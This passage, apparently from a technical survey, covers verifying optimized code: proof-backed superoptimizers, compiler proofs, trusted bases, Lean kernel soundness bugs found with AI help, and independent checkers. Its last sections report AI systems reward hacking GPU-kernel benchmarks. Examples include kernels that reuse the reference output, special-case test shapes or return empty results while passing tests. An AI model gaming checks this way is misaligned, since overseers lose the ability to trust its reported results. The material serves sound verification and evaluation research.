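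The overseer still has to trust the description of the mathematical function, the description of x86-64 instructions, and Coq's kernel. The theorem also doesn't cover Coq's translation of the checker into an ordinary program, the assembler that turns the candidate into machine code, or the processor. But no one has to trust the random search or follow the code it produced.

Kuepper and colleagues tested multiplication and squaring for nine primes on ten Intel and AMD processors. On average, CryptOpt's code was 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as Clang's, with both compilers at their highest optimization level. The results for multiplication varied widely:

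| Prime used by | Instructions | Speed relative to Clang | Speed relative to GCC | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 73 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.07 s |
| Curve25519 | 173 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.29 s |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 228 | 1.80 | 2.62 | 1.8 s |
| P-521 | 575 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 3.1 s |
| P-384 | 580 | 1.45 | 2.49 | 29 s |
| SIKEp434 | 968 | 1.70 | 2.43 | 315 s |

CryptOpt checks only the final version of each function, so checking adds little time to the search. Producing and checking all 18 functions took between 20 and 40 hours, depending on the computer. Kuepper and colleagues also tried STOKE on the same functions, and it found no correct program from scratch in more than three days. When it started from compiled code, it mostly timed out or produced invalid or wrong programs. Its one correct program was 73% slower than CryptOpt's version.

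The gains over experts' hand-written code are much smaller. In a complete elliptic-curve operation, CryptOpt's arithmetic made one of OpenSSL's Curve25519 implementations about 1% faster and another about 1% slower. For secp256k1, it was about 4% faster than the Bitcoin library's hand-written assembly. For established curves, the main benefit is that a computer can match expert code in a few hours, prove the result correct, and do this again for each new processor.

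### Proving the compiler instead

CompCert, the C compiler in which Csmith found bugs only outside the proved parts, avoids checking most of its output. It translates a program in more than a dozen passes. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) presents Coq proofs that most of these passes preserve the meaning of every program they can receive. Each proof uses a simulation relation like those that Dahiya and Bansal's checker looks for, but one that works for every program instead of a single pair of programs. Because each pass preserves meaning, the whole sequence does too.

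Course notes from the University of Washington compare translation validation with proving the compiler correct. Translation validation adds work to every compilation, while a compiler proof adds none once it is finished. But the proof has to cover every program, and it gets harder as the optimizations get more complex. Leroy's proof of the CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, and the code CompCert generated ran about 12% slower than GCC's at `-O2`.

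A proof of this kind would have been awkward for CryptOpt, because Kuepper and colleagues would have had to prove the whole random search correct and revise the proof whenever they changed the search. In CompCert itself, an unproved program does one difficult step, assigning variables to registers, and a proved checker then checks the result.

### SLOTHY and HOL Light

A third method is to prove each finished routine correct by itself. *Fast and Clean* (Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues, 2024) introduced SLOTHY, a superoptimizer for ARM processors. A programmer writes readable assembly code and chooses the instructions. SLOTHY then uses a constraint solver to choose the registers and the order of instructions, and may overlap successive passes of a loop. Its output is fast but hard to read, because it mixes unrelated calculations to keep the processor busy.

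SLOTHY can supply a certificate for its changes, namely a list of where each instruction went. One of the paper's examples has eight instructions. The first four load a number from address A, double it twice and store it back. The last four load a number from address B, square it twice and store it back. Mixing the two calculations moves the original instructions 1 to 8 to these positions:

1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5, 7, 8

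With this list of matching instructions, a checker only has to confirm that each instruction still does the same operation on results from the same earlier instructions. Without the list, the checker would have to find the matches itself.

This check is not enough if the calculations can affect each other through memory. Suppose A and B are the same address, which holds 1. The original code changes 1 to 4 and stores it, then loads the 4 and squares it twice, which gives 256. The rearranged code loads the second number before storing the first result, so it squares 1 twice and finishes with 1. SLOTHY does not track such dependencies, so someone has to show separately that there are none. Abdulrahman and colleagues built the basic check into SLOTHY but left an independent checker and proofs of the memory assumptions for later work.

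The developers of mlkem-native instead prove the final machine code correct in HOL Light. Their library implements ML-KEM, a standard key-agreement method that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Amazon Web Services' *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that SLOTHY optimized the library's code for 64-bit ARM and that HOL Light proofs cover the optimized code. The proofs use tools and processor descriptions from s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of verified arithmetic.

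One of the theorems concerns the number-theoretic transform, which speeds up polynomial multiplication. If every input is between −8,191 and 8,191, the theorem guarantees that each output equals the mathematically correct value modulo 3,329 and lies between −23,594 and 23,594. The range matters because each output has to fit in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. The proof works symbolically through the actual bytes of the machine code, so it does not depend on SLOTHY or the assembler.

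Here a mathematical definition replaces the reference program. Developers can also prove a readable version correct and then prove that the optimized version is equivalent to it. *Fast and Clean* proposes dividing the work this way, and *Relational Hoare Logic* describes HOL Light proofs of such equivalence for s2n-bignum.

The three methods divide the work differently:

| System | What people prove | Work for each new program |
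|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Most compiler passes are correct for all programs | None |
| CryptOpt | The checker never accepts wrong code | An automatic check lasting up to a few minutes |
| mlkem-native | Each assembly routine computes the right function | A new proof, sometimes thousands of lines long |

### Verified code in use

Several of these proofs now cover widely used software. Kuepper and colleagues report that all major web browsers used arithmetic from Fiat Cryptography by 2023. *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* (Kostic, 2026) reports that Amazon has added mlkem-native to AWS-LC, its main cryptographic library. AWS-LC also supplies cryptography by default to rustls, a popular library for secure connections. The optimized assembly makes ML-KEM 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast on Amazon's ARM processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86.

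Different parts of mlkem-native have proofs of different strengths. The proofs for its ARM and x86 assembly show that the code computes the right answer, stays within its memory and, where it handles secrets, does not leak them through the timing effects included in the processor model. For the C code, the developers use CBMC, a tool based on SMT solvers, to prove that there is no undefined behaviour such as overflow, and they rely on tests to check that the code computes the right answer. They describe the C proofs as fundamentally weaker because a bug anywhere in CBMC or the solver could produce a false result, and no small kernel would catch it.

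Apple has published its implementations of ML-KEM and the related signature standard ML-DSA, with proofs that they follow the official specifications. Amazon has also added a routine for encrypting stored data to s2n-bignum. In *Formally verified AES-XTS*, the company describes the assembly as too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. The routine accepts between 16 bytes and 16 megabytes of data and processes five blocks at a time, with special handling for an incomplete final block.

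### What the proofs cost

Proof effort varies greatly even within one library. Kostic and Chapman (2026) report that 500 lines of ML-KEM code for the number-theoretic transform needed 300 to 400 lines of proof, while a 150-line routine for choosing random numbers needed 2,800. One likely reason is that the second routine discards numbers that are too large, so its later steps depend on the data. AI has begun to reduce the work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that an agent wrote a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

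Checking can also be slow. Rao and colleagues found that HOL Light needs several hours to check the largest theorems in s2n-bignum. Sometimes the slowness comes from how the checker is written. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler with certificate checks for its optimizations. One of these checks was too slow to use until a coding agent replaced an inefficient data structure.

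Cryptography suits these methods unusually well because its routines are short, have exact mathematical definitions and mostly avoid branches. They also run often enough to justify the effort. Amazon Web Services (2024) gave the example of a bug in a rarely used part of its code for X25519, a key exchange method, when its services were handling 50 million secure requests a second. At that rate, an error that affected one request in a trillion would occur about every five and a half hours. Most software has a looser specification and changes more often, so a proof would be harder to write and would go out of date sooner.

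A checker that accepts only what it can prove will also reject some correct code. CryptOpt rarely has this problem because its builders designed the search to make only changes that the checker can follow. As a result, the search never tries many other possible improvements, such as combining two field operations, which makes one hand-optimized implementation of Curve25519 faster than CryptOpt's. The number of rejected candidates therefore does not measure how much speed is lost by requiring proofs.

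CryptOpt can optimize code even when its checker cannot be used. Kuepper and colleagues used its optimizer on C code from the Bitcoin library and produced arithmetic code that also ran faster than the library's hand-written assembly. They left the result unverified because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program for the checker to use as a verified reference.

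## Errors in what the checker takes for granted

CryptOpt's theorem guarantees nothing if its description of x86-64 instructions is wrong, and every other way of checking code depends on something similar. A checker's trusted base is the set of components in which an error could, by itself, let a wrong candidate through. CryptOpt's trusted base includes its description of each instruction but not its random search.

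The trusted base of a superoptimizer that uses an SMT solver includes the model of the processor, the code that turns programs into formulas, and the solver. A proof assistant has a proof kernel in place of the solver. In both cases the checker is a compiled program, so the trusted base also includes its compiler and its runtime (the code that handles memory management and similar tasks while the program runs).

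The statement to be proved also has to be right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in the proof assistant Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement with a working kernel. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse, because people could take a valid proof of it for a proof of the real theorem.

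### Models of the processor

A solver works from a model, a formal description of what each instruction does. If the model described `negx` as Massalin's explanation did, with the flag set exactly when the register was nonzero, the correct and faulty versions of signum would have identical formulas. The solver would reason correctly from this model and find no counterexample, so the checker would let the faulty version replace the correct one.

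People usually write these descriptions from the manufacturer's manual. Strata, a system that Heule and others presented in 2016, learned them from the processor instead. It combined instructions whose meaning was known into short programs, searching for one that behaved like an unknown instruction. The meaning of that program then served as the instruction's description, and Strata could use the newly described instruction to describe harder ones. It described 1,795 instruction variants this way, counting versions of an instruction with different kinds of operand separately. Where hand-written descriptions also existed, Strata's matched them for all but 50 instructions, and in those 50 the hand-written description was wrong.

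Strata had errors of its own. In *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set*, Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) started from Strata's descriptions, corrected several, and wrote the missing ones by hand from Intel's manual. The result covers every current instruction that an ordinary single-threaded program can use on Intel's Haswell processors, 3,155 variants in all. They compared it with real hardware on more than 7,000 instruction-level tests and also ran GCC's "torture" test programs. Their slides, *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level ISA*, report at least eight errors in Intel's manual and two in the rules Strata used to simplify its formulas.

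Testing a model has the same limits as testing a program. If the description of an instruction were wrong for only one value of a 32-bit operand, 7,000 random tests of that instruction would have about one chance in 600,000 of revealing the error.

Manuals also leave some results undefined. For instance, the x86 overflow flag has no specified value after certain rotations of a register's bits, and Intel and AMD processors can set it differently. A program that jumps according to that flag may therefore make a system call on one machine and not on the other. A model can allow for this by treating the flag as arbitrary, so that the checker rejects any candidate whose result depends on it. If the model instead copies one processor's behavior, tests on that processor will confirm the model, and the checker may accept code that fails elsewhere.

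Running accepted candidates on a real processor is an easy safeguard, because the run does not depend on the model. Tests with Csmith exposed CompCert's incomplete description of the PowerPC in much the same way. For signum, a single run on −2^31 would show that both the program and the model were wrong, but the tester would have to think to try that input.

### Solvers

A false counterexample from a solver is easy to expose, but if the solver wrongly reports that none exists, the checker accepts a wrong candidate.

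In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su looked for both kinds of error in two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4. They built formulas whose answers they knew in advance. For example, x > 3 is true when x = 5, and y < 2 is true when y = 1. They add a variable z with z = x + y, and replace x in the first formula with z − y. The combined formula, z − y > 3 and y < 2 and z = x + y, must have a solution, because x = 5, y = 1 and z = 6 still work, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong. Over four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which made a solver give a wrong answer.

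In a second campaign, the same researchers replaced operators in existing formulas, such as < with ≤, and compared the two solvers' answers. After a year they had 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 that produced wrong answers. These totals show that mature solvers, which many verification tools rely on, can give wrong answers. They do not show how often an equivalence checker accepts bad code, because the first campaign concentrated on arithmetic and text strings, while equivalence checkers mostly use bit-vectors and arrays. Many of the test formulas also looked nothing like those that come from programs.

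When a solver supplies a certificate, its correctness no longer has to be taken on trust. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) describe a bug in which Lean's automated prover `grind` could treat two ways of writing the same bit-vector as different values. In one case `grind` built a proof on that mistake, and the kernel rejected it. A similar mistake could have gone unnoticed in a solver that supplied only a verdict.

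Few wrong rewrites have been confirmed from superoptimizers with exact checkers. Massalin and the GNU superoptimizer's developer, who used weaker checks, had found no wrong results either. But a checker's verdict does not reveal errors in its model or solver, and users may not recognize their effects. When several benchmark programs misbehaved after Souper had optimized them, undefined behaviour in the original programs was a plausible explanation, but a wrong rewrite could have produced similar symptoms.

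### Proof kernels

Lean's kernel does more than HOL Light's. It has built-in support for inductive types, data types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. When a user declares such a type, the kernel checks the declaration and generates the rule for proofs by induction over it. A mistake in either step can make a contradiction provable, from which every other statement follows.

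On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The disproof had no visible gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the cause was a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, in which the new type appears inside another one, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a declaration into a simpler form, and the translation dropped certain parts before anything had checked them. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers produced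 a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

An ordinary user would not have run into this bug, because Lean's front end catches the faulty declaration. Triggering it took a program that sent the declaration directly to the kernel. Some people later suggested blocking such programs. De Moura, who created Lean, rejected the idea because an attacker could also edit the files that store compiled proofs or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input however it arrives.

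AI tools found several more kernel bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found others with the company's internal models. One of these, described in Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, involved a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal. The test can miss some true equalities. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it found, and inferred from A = B and B = C that A = C. This inference is correct, but it meant that the kernel could fail to confirm an equality and later accept it. A carefully built input used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate an induction rule that contradicted itself.

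Another bug made Lean's kernel skip a check that stops users from extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this check because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If one such proof contained 0 and another contained 1, extracting the numbers would give 0 = 1. The kernel skipped the check in one situation where it failed to detect that it was handling a proposition.

The proof assistant Rocq was affected as well as Lean. Researchers using Claude found seven bugs in its kernel in 2026. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that both systems put too much into their kernels. Earlier bugs in Rocq came from recursive functions and pattern matching, which its kernel handles directly. HOL Light and Isabelle instead derive such features from a few basic axioms, in code outside the kernel. Paulson describes deriving them as hard work, but an error in that code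 cannot produce a false theorem. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, so a smaller kernel reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### The compiler and runtime

A correct kernel can still give a wrong answer if the software beneath it fails. An experiment in April 2026 showed how such failures affect verified programs in general. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs.

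To keep Claude from learning that the code was verified and giving up early, the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, then had Claude attack the code. Claude set up 16 fuzzers and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on past attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory error in the verified code but two problems outside it.

One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which let a program write past the end of a block of memory. For an extreme request, the runtime's calculation of how much memory to set aside overflowed and gave a result that was far too small. This affected every version of Lean up to that time, and so potentially any Lean program that used the same kind of array. The other problem was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP archive headers. That code used a length stated in the archive without comparing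 it with the size of the file, and crashed when memory ran out.

The clean result for the verified code is less informative than the number of runs suggests. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language design prevents most of those even in programs without theorems. Claude also credited the type system in its assessment. The experiment therefore tested Lean's safety as a programming language more than it tested the proof that decompression reverses compression.

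Bugs in Lean's runtime can also make the kernel accept invalid proofs. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The counter had 32 bits, and according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, forcing it past its maximum could make the runtime free an object still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction. Lean also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean accept incorrect results. Lean now requires a version without those bugs.

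A proof depends more directly on the compiler when it relies on compiled code. Lean's kernel can evaluate a function by following its logical definition step by step, which is slow. Lean also offers native evaluation, which compiles the function, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a case in which the two methods gave different answers. The function involved extracts a piece of text at a given position. For an impossibly distant position, its logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two answers gave a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

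The kernel had applied its rules correctly in this case. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one revealed the problem by including an extra axiom from native evaluation. An overseer can refuse proofs with such axioms, but the runtime bugs left no sign in the axiom list.

### Whether a second checker solves the problem

The usual response to kernel bugs is to recheck each proof with an independent program. If two checkers each accepted one wrong proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one wrong proof in a million would pass both. This calculation assumes wrong proofs occur at random, but someone who knows both checkers can look for a proof that passes both, as happened with the Collatz disproof.

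The second checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Its current version rejected Kumar's proof, but a week-old version accepted it because of a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. The older version did examine the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it didn't check whether an expression that extracts a field from a record named the right type of record. Kumar's proof had an expression that named the wrong type in the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

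The two bugs were easy to combine. When a checker skips part of a proof, that part can contain anything, including something that exploits a bug in another checker. Lean's notice about the bug made the same point and warned users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

The bugs may not have been completely separate. *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, attributes both missing checks to Lean's kernel, while de Moura mentions the second only in connection with nanoda. If the database is right, the two checkers shared a weakness. The entry's severity score is 6.8 out of 10, which counts as medium, partly because an attacker has to get a victim to run a hostile program, for example by building a project that contains one.

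A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel for a simpler reason. Its treatment of inductive types was a translation of the official code. The 2026 bugs affected the three checkers differently:

| Bug | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped parts of nested types | accepted a false proof | old version accepted it through another bug | had the same bug |
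| Changing answers about equality | accepted a false proof | rejected it | not reported |
| Propositions mistaken for data | accepted a false proof | accepted it too | believed unaffected |
| Overflow of the reference counter | could accept a false proof | unaffected | uses the same runtime |

The third row shows that checkers can fail on the same proof without any obvious copying. Nanoda is a separate program written in a different language, yet it accepted the same false proof. Both programs implement the same complicated logic, and their programmers may have found the same parts difficult. Programmers working separately in Knight and Leveson's experiment also made many of the same errors.

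Rechecking a proof with the same kernel also gives some protection if it happens in a separate process. A hostile program running alongside the kernel can interfere with it, so Lean's developers recommend exporting the proof and checking the exported copy elsewhere. Three of the soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0 did not affect people who did this. Two others did, and guarding against them required a different checker.

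Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort of storing full proofs for them. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, had caught every mistake OpenAI had found in Lean's kernel by then. OpenAI was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker had exposed a false theorem in ordinary use. But running nanoda would have protected a user who received a false proof that exploited one of those mistakes.

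That protection depends on keeping every checker up to date. Between July 25 and July 28, no fixed version of Lean's kernel existed, so only an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped the Collatz disproof. After July 28, an up-to-date version of either Lean or nanoda would have stopped it. Public bug reports make old versions easier to attack, because they explain what the checker misses. The disproof appeared within days of the report on nanoda. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

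### Checkers with proofs of their own

Several checkers may all fail in the same way, but a proof about a checker can rule out a whole class of errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes two attempts to build a Lean checker backed by such a proof. The first justified every step in a simpler logic based on sets. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

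The second, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so all of it can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that the proof does not slow con-leche down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

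Some software must still be trusted. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a mistake in it. Con-leche is also written in Lean, so it depends on the same compiler and runtime as other Lean programs. To address this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that exploited Lean's runtime would be very unlikely to work against Rust's as well, so using both checkers protects against errors that two checkers with the same runtime would share.

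Lean has included both programs, along with nanoda and lean4lean, since October 2026, and one command runs a proof through all of them. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, but the developers wanted checkers that could handle proofs from untrusted sources.

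Some formal proofs are now so large that they are hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Xena's author was asked to examine it, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory just to compile it. At least one other Lean project exceeds 50 million lines. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of this size, which need a more compact format for exported proofs and a way to recheck only what has changed.

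## How searching against a check weakens it

The third premise requires a checker that stays correct under pressure from the search. Some of that pressure comes from simple arithmetic and exists even when the search cannot adapt to the checker.

### How many accepted candidates are right

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, and only one is right. The check always accepts right candidates, but it also accepts one wrong candidate in 10,000. It will then accept the right candidate and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the accepted candidates are right, even though the check gave the correct verdict 99.99% of the time. If a share p of all candidates is right and the check accepts a share a of the wrong ones, the share of accepted candidates that is right is:

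p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

| Right candidates | Wrong candidates that pass | Share of accepted candidates that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.999% |

A second check with the same error rate would fix the first case, letting through only about one in 10,000 of the 100 wrong survivors, if wrong programs that passed the first check were no more likely than any other wrong program to pass the second. Two rounds of random testing don't meet that condition, because the wrong programs that survive the first round tend to be those that rarely fail, like the version of signum that is wrong only for −2^31. These will probably survive the second round too.

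Language models propose correct candidates much more often than blind enumeration does. In an experiment in *sail-x86* (2026), a paper that presents a formal model of x86-64 processors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to shorten 5,446 blocks of machine code and proposed shorter versions of 789. Automatic checks proved 714 of the proposals equivalent to the originals, refuted 41 and could not settle 29. The other five were not valid assembly code. At least 90% of the proposals were therefore right, as in the last row of the table.

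In 39 of the 41 wrong proposals, however, the model had deleted an instruction that changes the stack pointer, the register that marks where a program's temporary storage currently ends. The code after the block needs that register, and the check always compared it. A check that left it out might have accepted all 39, which would have made about 5% of the accepted code wrong. Such a check would then have passed nearly all of this model's wrong proposals, even if it rarely passed wrong programs chosen at random. The value of a in the formula therefore depends on the search as well as the check.

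### Selecting for speed

An optimizer keeps the fastest candidate that passes the check, and an easy way to make a program faster is to leave out some of the work it is supposed to do.

Suppose 1,000 candidates pass a check, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong. If each candidate is equally likely to be the fastest, the fastest has a 1% chance of being wrong. But if the right programs are at most twice as fast as the reference, and one of the wrong programs runs ten times as fast because it skips the main calculation, a search that picks the fastest candidate is certain to choose a wrong one, even though 99% of the accepted candidates are right.

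A longer search is more likely to find a wrong program that passes the check. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong program that is very fast and passes, the chance of getting at least one is 63% after 10,000 attempts and over 99% after 50,000. Once the search has found one, more searching helps only if it finds a correct program that is even faster, and there may not be one.

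This is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Even a search that picks instructions at random and keeps the fastest program that passes can do this, although the term suggests an intention to cheat.

### KernelBench and the AI CUDA Engineer

Most of the evidence comes from AI-written GPU kernels. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a kernel is a small program that each thread runs on its own part of the data. Companies spend heavily on running kernels for AI models, so a faster one can be worth a lot. There is usually a slower reference program to compare it against, written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

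KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 250 problems of this kind. Its test runs the candidate and the reference on five random inputs, all of the same shape (the same dimensions). It accepts the candidate if every number in the output satisfies:

|candidate − reference| ≤ t + t × |candidate|

The tolerance t was originally 0.01. Later versions use 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to build on the best ones. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, programmers who examined the published kernels found that one with a reported speedup of about 150 times was actually slower than PyTorch. Its output went into memory that still held the reference program's answer, so the kernel passed the test without computing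 the answer itself. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code, tightened the tests and said it would revise its paper.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) lists the kinds of shortcut researchers have documented in this system and another, CUDA-L1. Some kernels reused output memory, some returned a result before the GPU had computed it, and some relied on the test input staying the same.

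Later experiments found kernels that exploited the choice of test values. KernelBench draws many of its inputs from between 0 and 1. One problem calls for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the tests. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times.

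A kernel can also skip work and still pass when the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance. Softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, gives very small outputs when the list is long. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), the largest correct output for one softmax problem was about four millionths, well within the tolerance, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. Two kernels in that experiment exploited this. A separate scan for cheating missed them because it looked for calls to ready-made library routines, and these kernels made none.

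In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench problems, retrying until each one passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the kernels that passed were empty and never read or wrote memory. The researchers could not tell whether the model had failed silently or stopped too early. The two problems call for functions that return any number between 0 and 1 unchanged, which may explain how the empty kernels passed.

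Zhang, Yu and colleagues retested seven leading models to measure how much such kernels inflate the reported results. They ran each kernel on its usual inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also turned on a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication but slightly reduces precision, because most users would have it on. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

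Most of that drop came from the fairer speed comparison, but on problems with a single operation, the additional inputs alone reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17. Each score was that of the fastest accepted kernel in five attempts, so even this small amount of selection for speed produced the effect.

### An audit of accepted kernels

These examples do not show how common the problem is. In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha audited kernels from a public collection of training examples for Dr. Kernel, a system that writes GPU code. They selected kernels for seven types of operation, such as matrix multiplication and softmax, that had a recorded speedup, the collection's only sign that a kernel had passed its own tests. After they removed kernels they could not test and those that failed because of the compiler or the test setup, 2,638 remained.

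Ten of their tests applied to this collection, and some needed no tolerance. In one, they put infinities and NaNs (invalid results) into the input and checked that these appeared in the same places in the output as in the reference's output. In another, five runs on the same input had to give identical bytes. Other tests used larger and smaller numbers, new shapes or less precise number formats, with tolerances based on how rounding errors build up in a sum.

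An audit found that 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, had faults that would fail at any tolerance, and that 62.1% failed at least one test. KernelBench's original test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted. One of the broken kernels was a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of about four times. It was fast because it returned the same piece of memory on every call, which also meant that each new result overwrote the previous one.

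An obvious objection is that the tests were too strict. Shah and Shrestha give four answers:

1. Seven kernels of their own passed every test that applied to them. They had used six of these to set the tolerances, so only the seventh was an independent check of them.
2. They introduced errors of known size into correct programs. Each tolerance lay above the rounding noise of a correct program and below the error of a wrong one, though in one case the margin above was only 1.2 times.
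3. They ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and it agreed with their reimplementation on 98.5%. This shows that they represented the ordinary test fairly, but not that their own tests were reasonable.
4. They examined 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to be wrong or not depending on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the audit's scope.

The fourth answer is the most relevant to the objection, but it only partly supports the audit. Shah and Shrestha chose the 31 kernels to cover every kind of failure, so the shares cannot be applied to all 1,487 disputed kernels.

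The 39.5% also depends heavily on one test, which 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed by replacing a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. Without that test, the figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that the test is fair even if a kernel's author never meant it to receive such inputs, because each kernel was offered as a replacement for a particular PyTorch module and should behave as that module does. They also point out that a NaN during the training of an AI model usually means something has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number hides the problem. Their argument is reasonable for a replacement that people will use without reading. But an overseer who knows that NaNs cannot occur should use the lower figure, which is still high for code that has already passed a test.

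The same tests gave a milder result for Sakana's published archive. All 213 kernels tested failed at least one test, mostly because they support only 32-bit numbers. Leaving that limitation aside, 43 (20.2%) failed, usually because they did not work for a new shape. Only one gave wrong values on the more varied inputs.

Tightening the tolerance alone would not fix the usual test. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment with deliberately faulty kernels in which a tolerance fitted to each operation raised the share of faults found from 73% to 82%, but also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct kernels. A better choice of inputs can help more. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a checker that varies the inputs and compares the results with a more precise reference. It caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and accepted the other 15, although a set that small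 provides little evidence about rare errors.

### Language models as judges

Some systems have a language model judge the code. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for this approach in the T-LLM compiler. If this means that it accepts 33.8% of wrong programs, then its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is right by at most three. When half the candidates are right, at most about 75% of the accepted ones will be. When one in a million is right, at most about three in a million of the accepted ones will be. The figure could instead mean that about a third of the programs it accepts are wrong.

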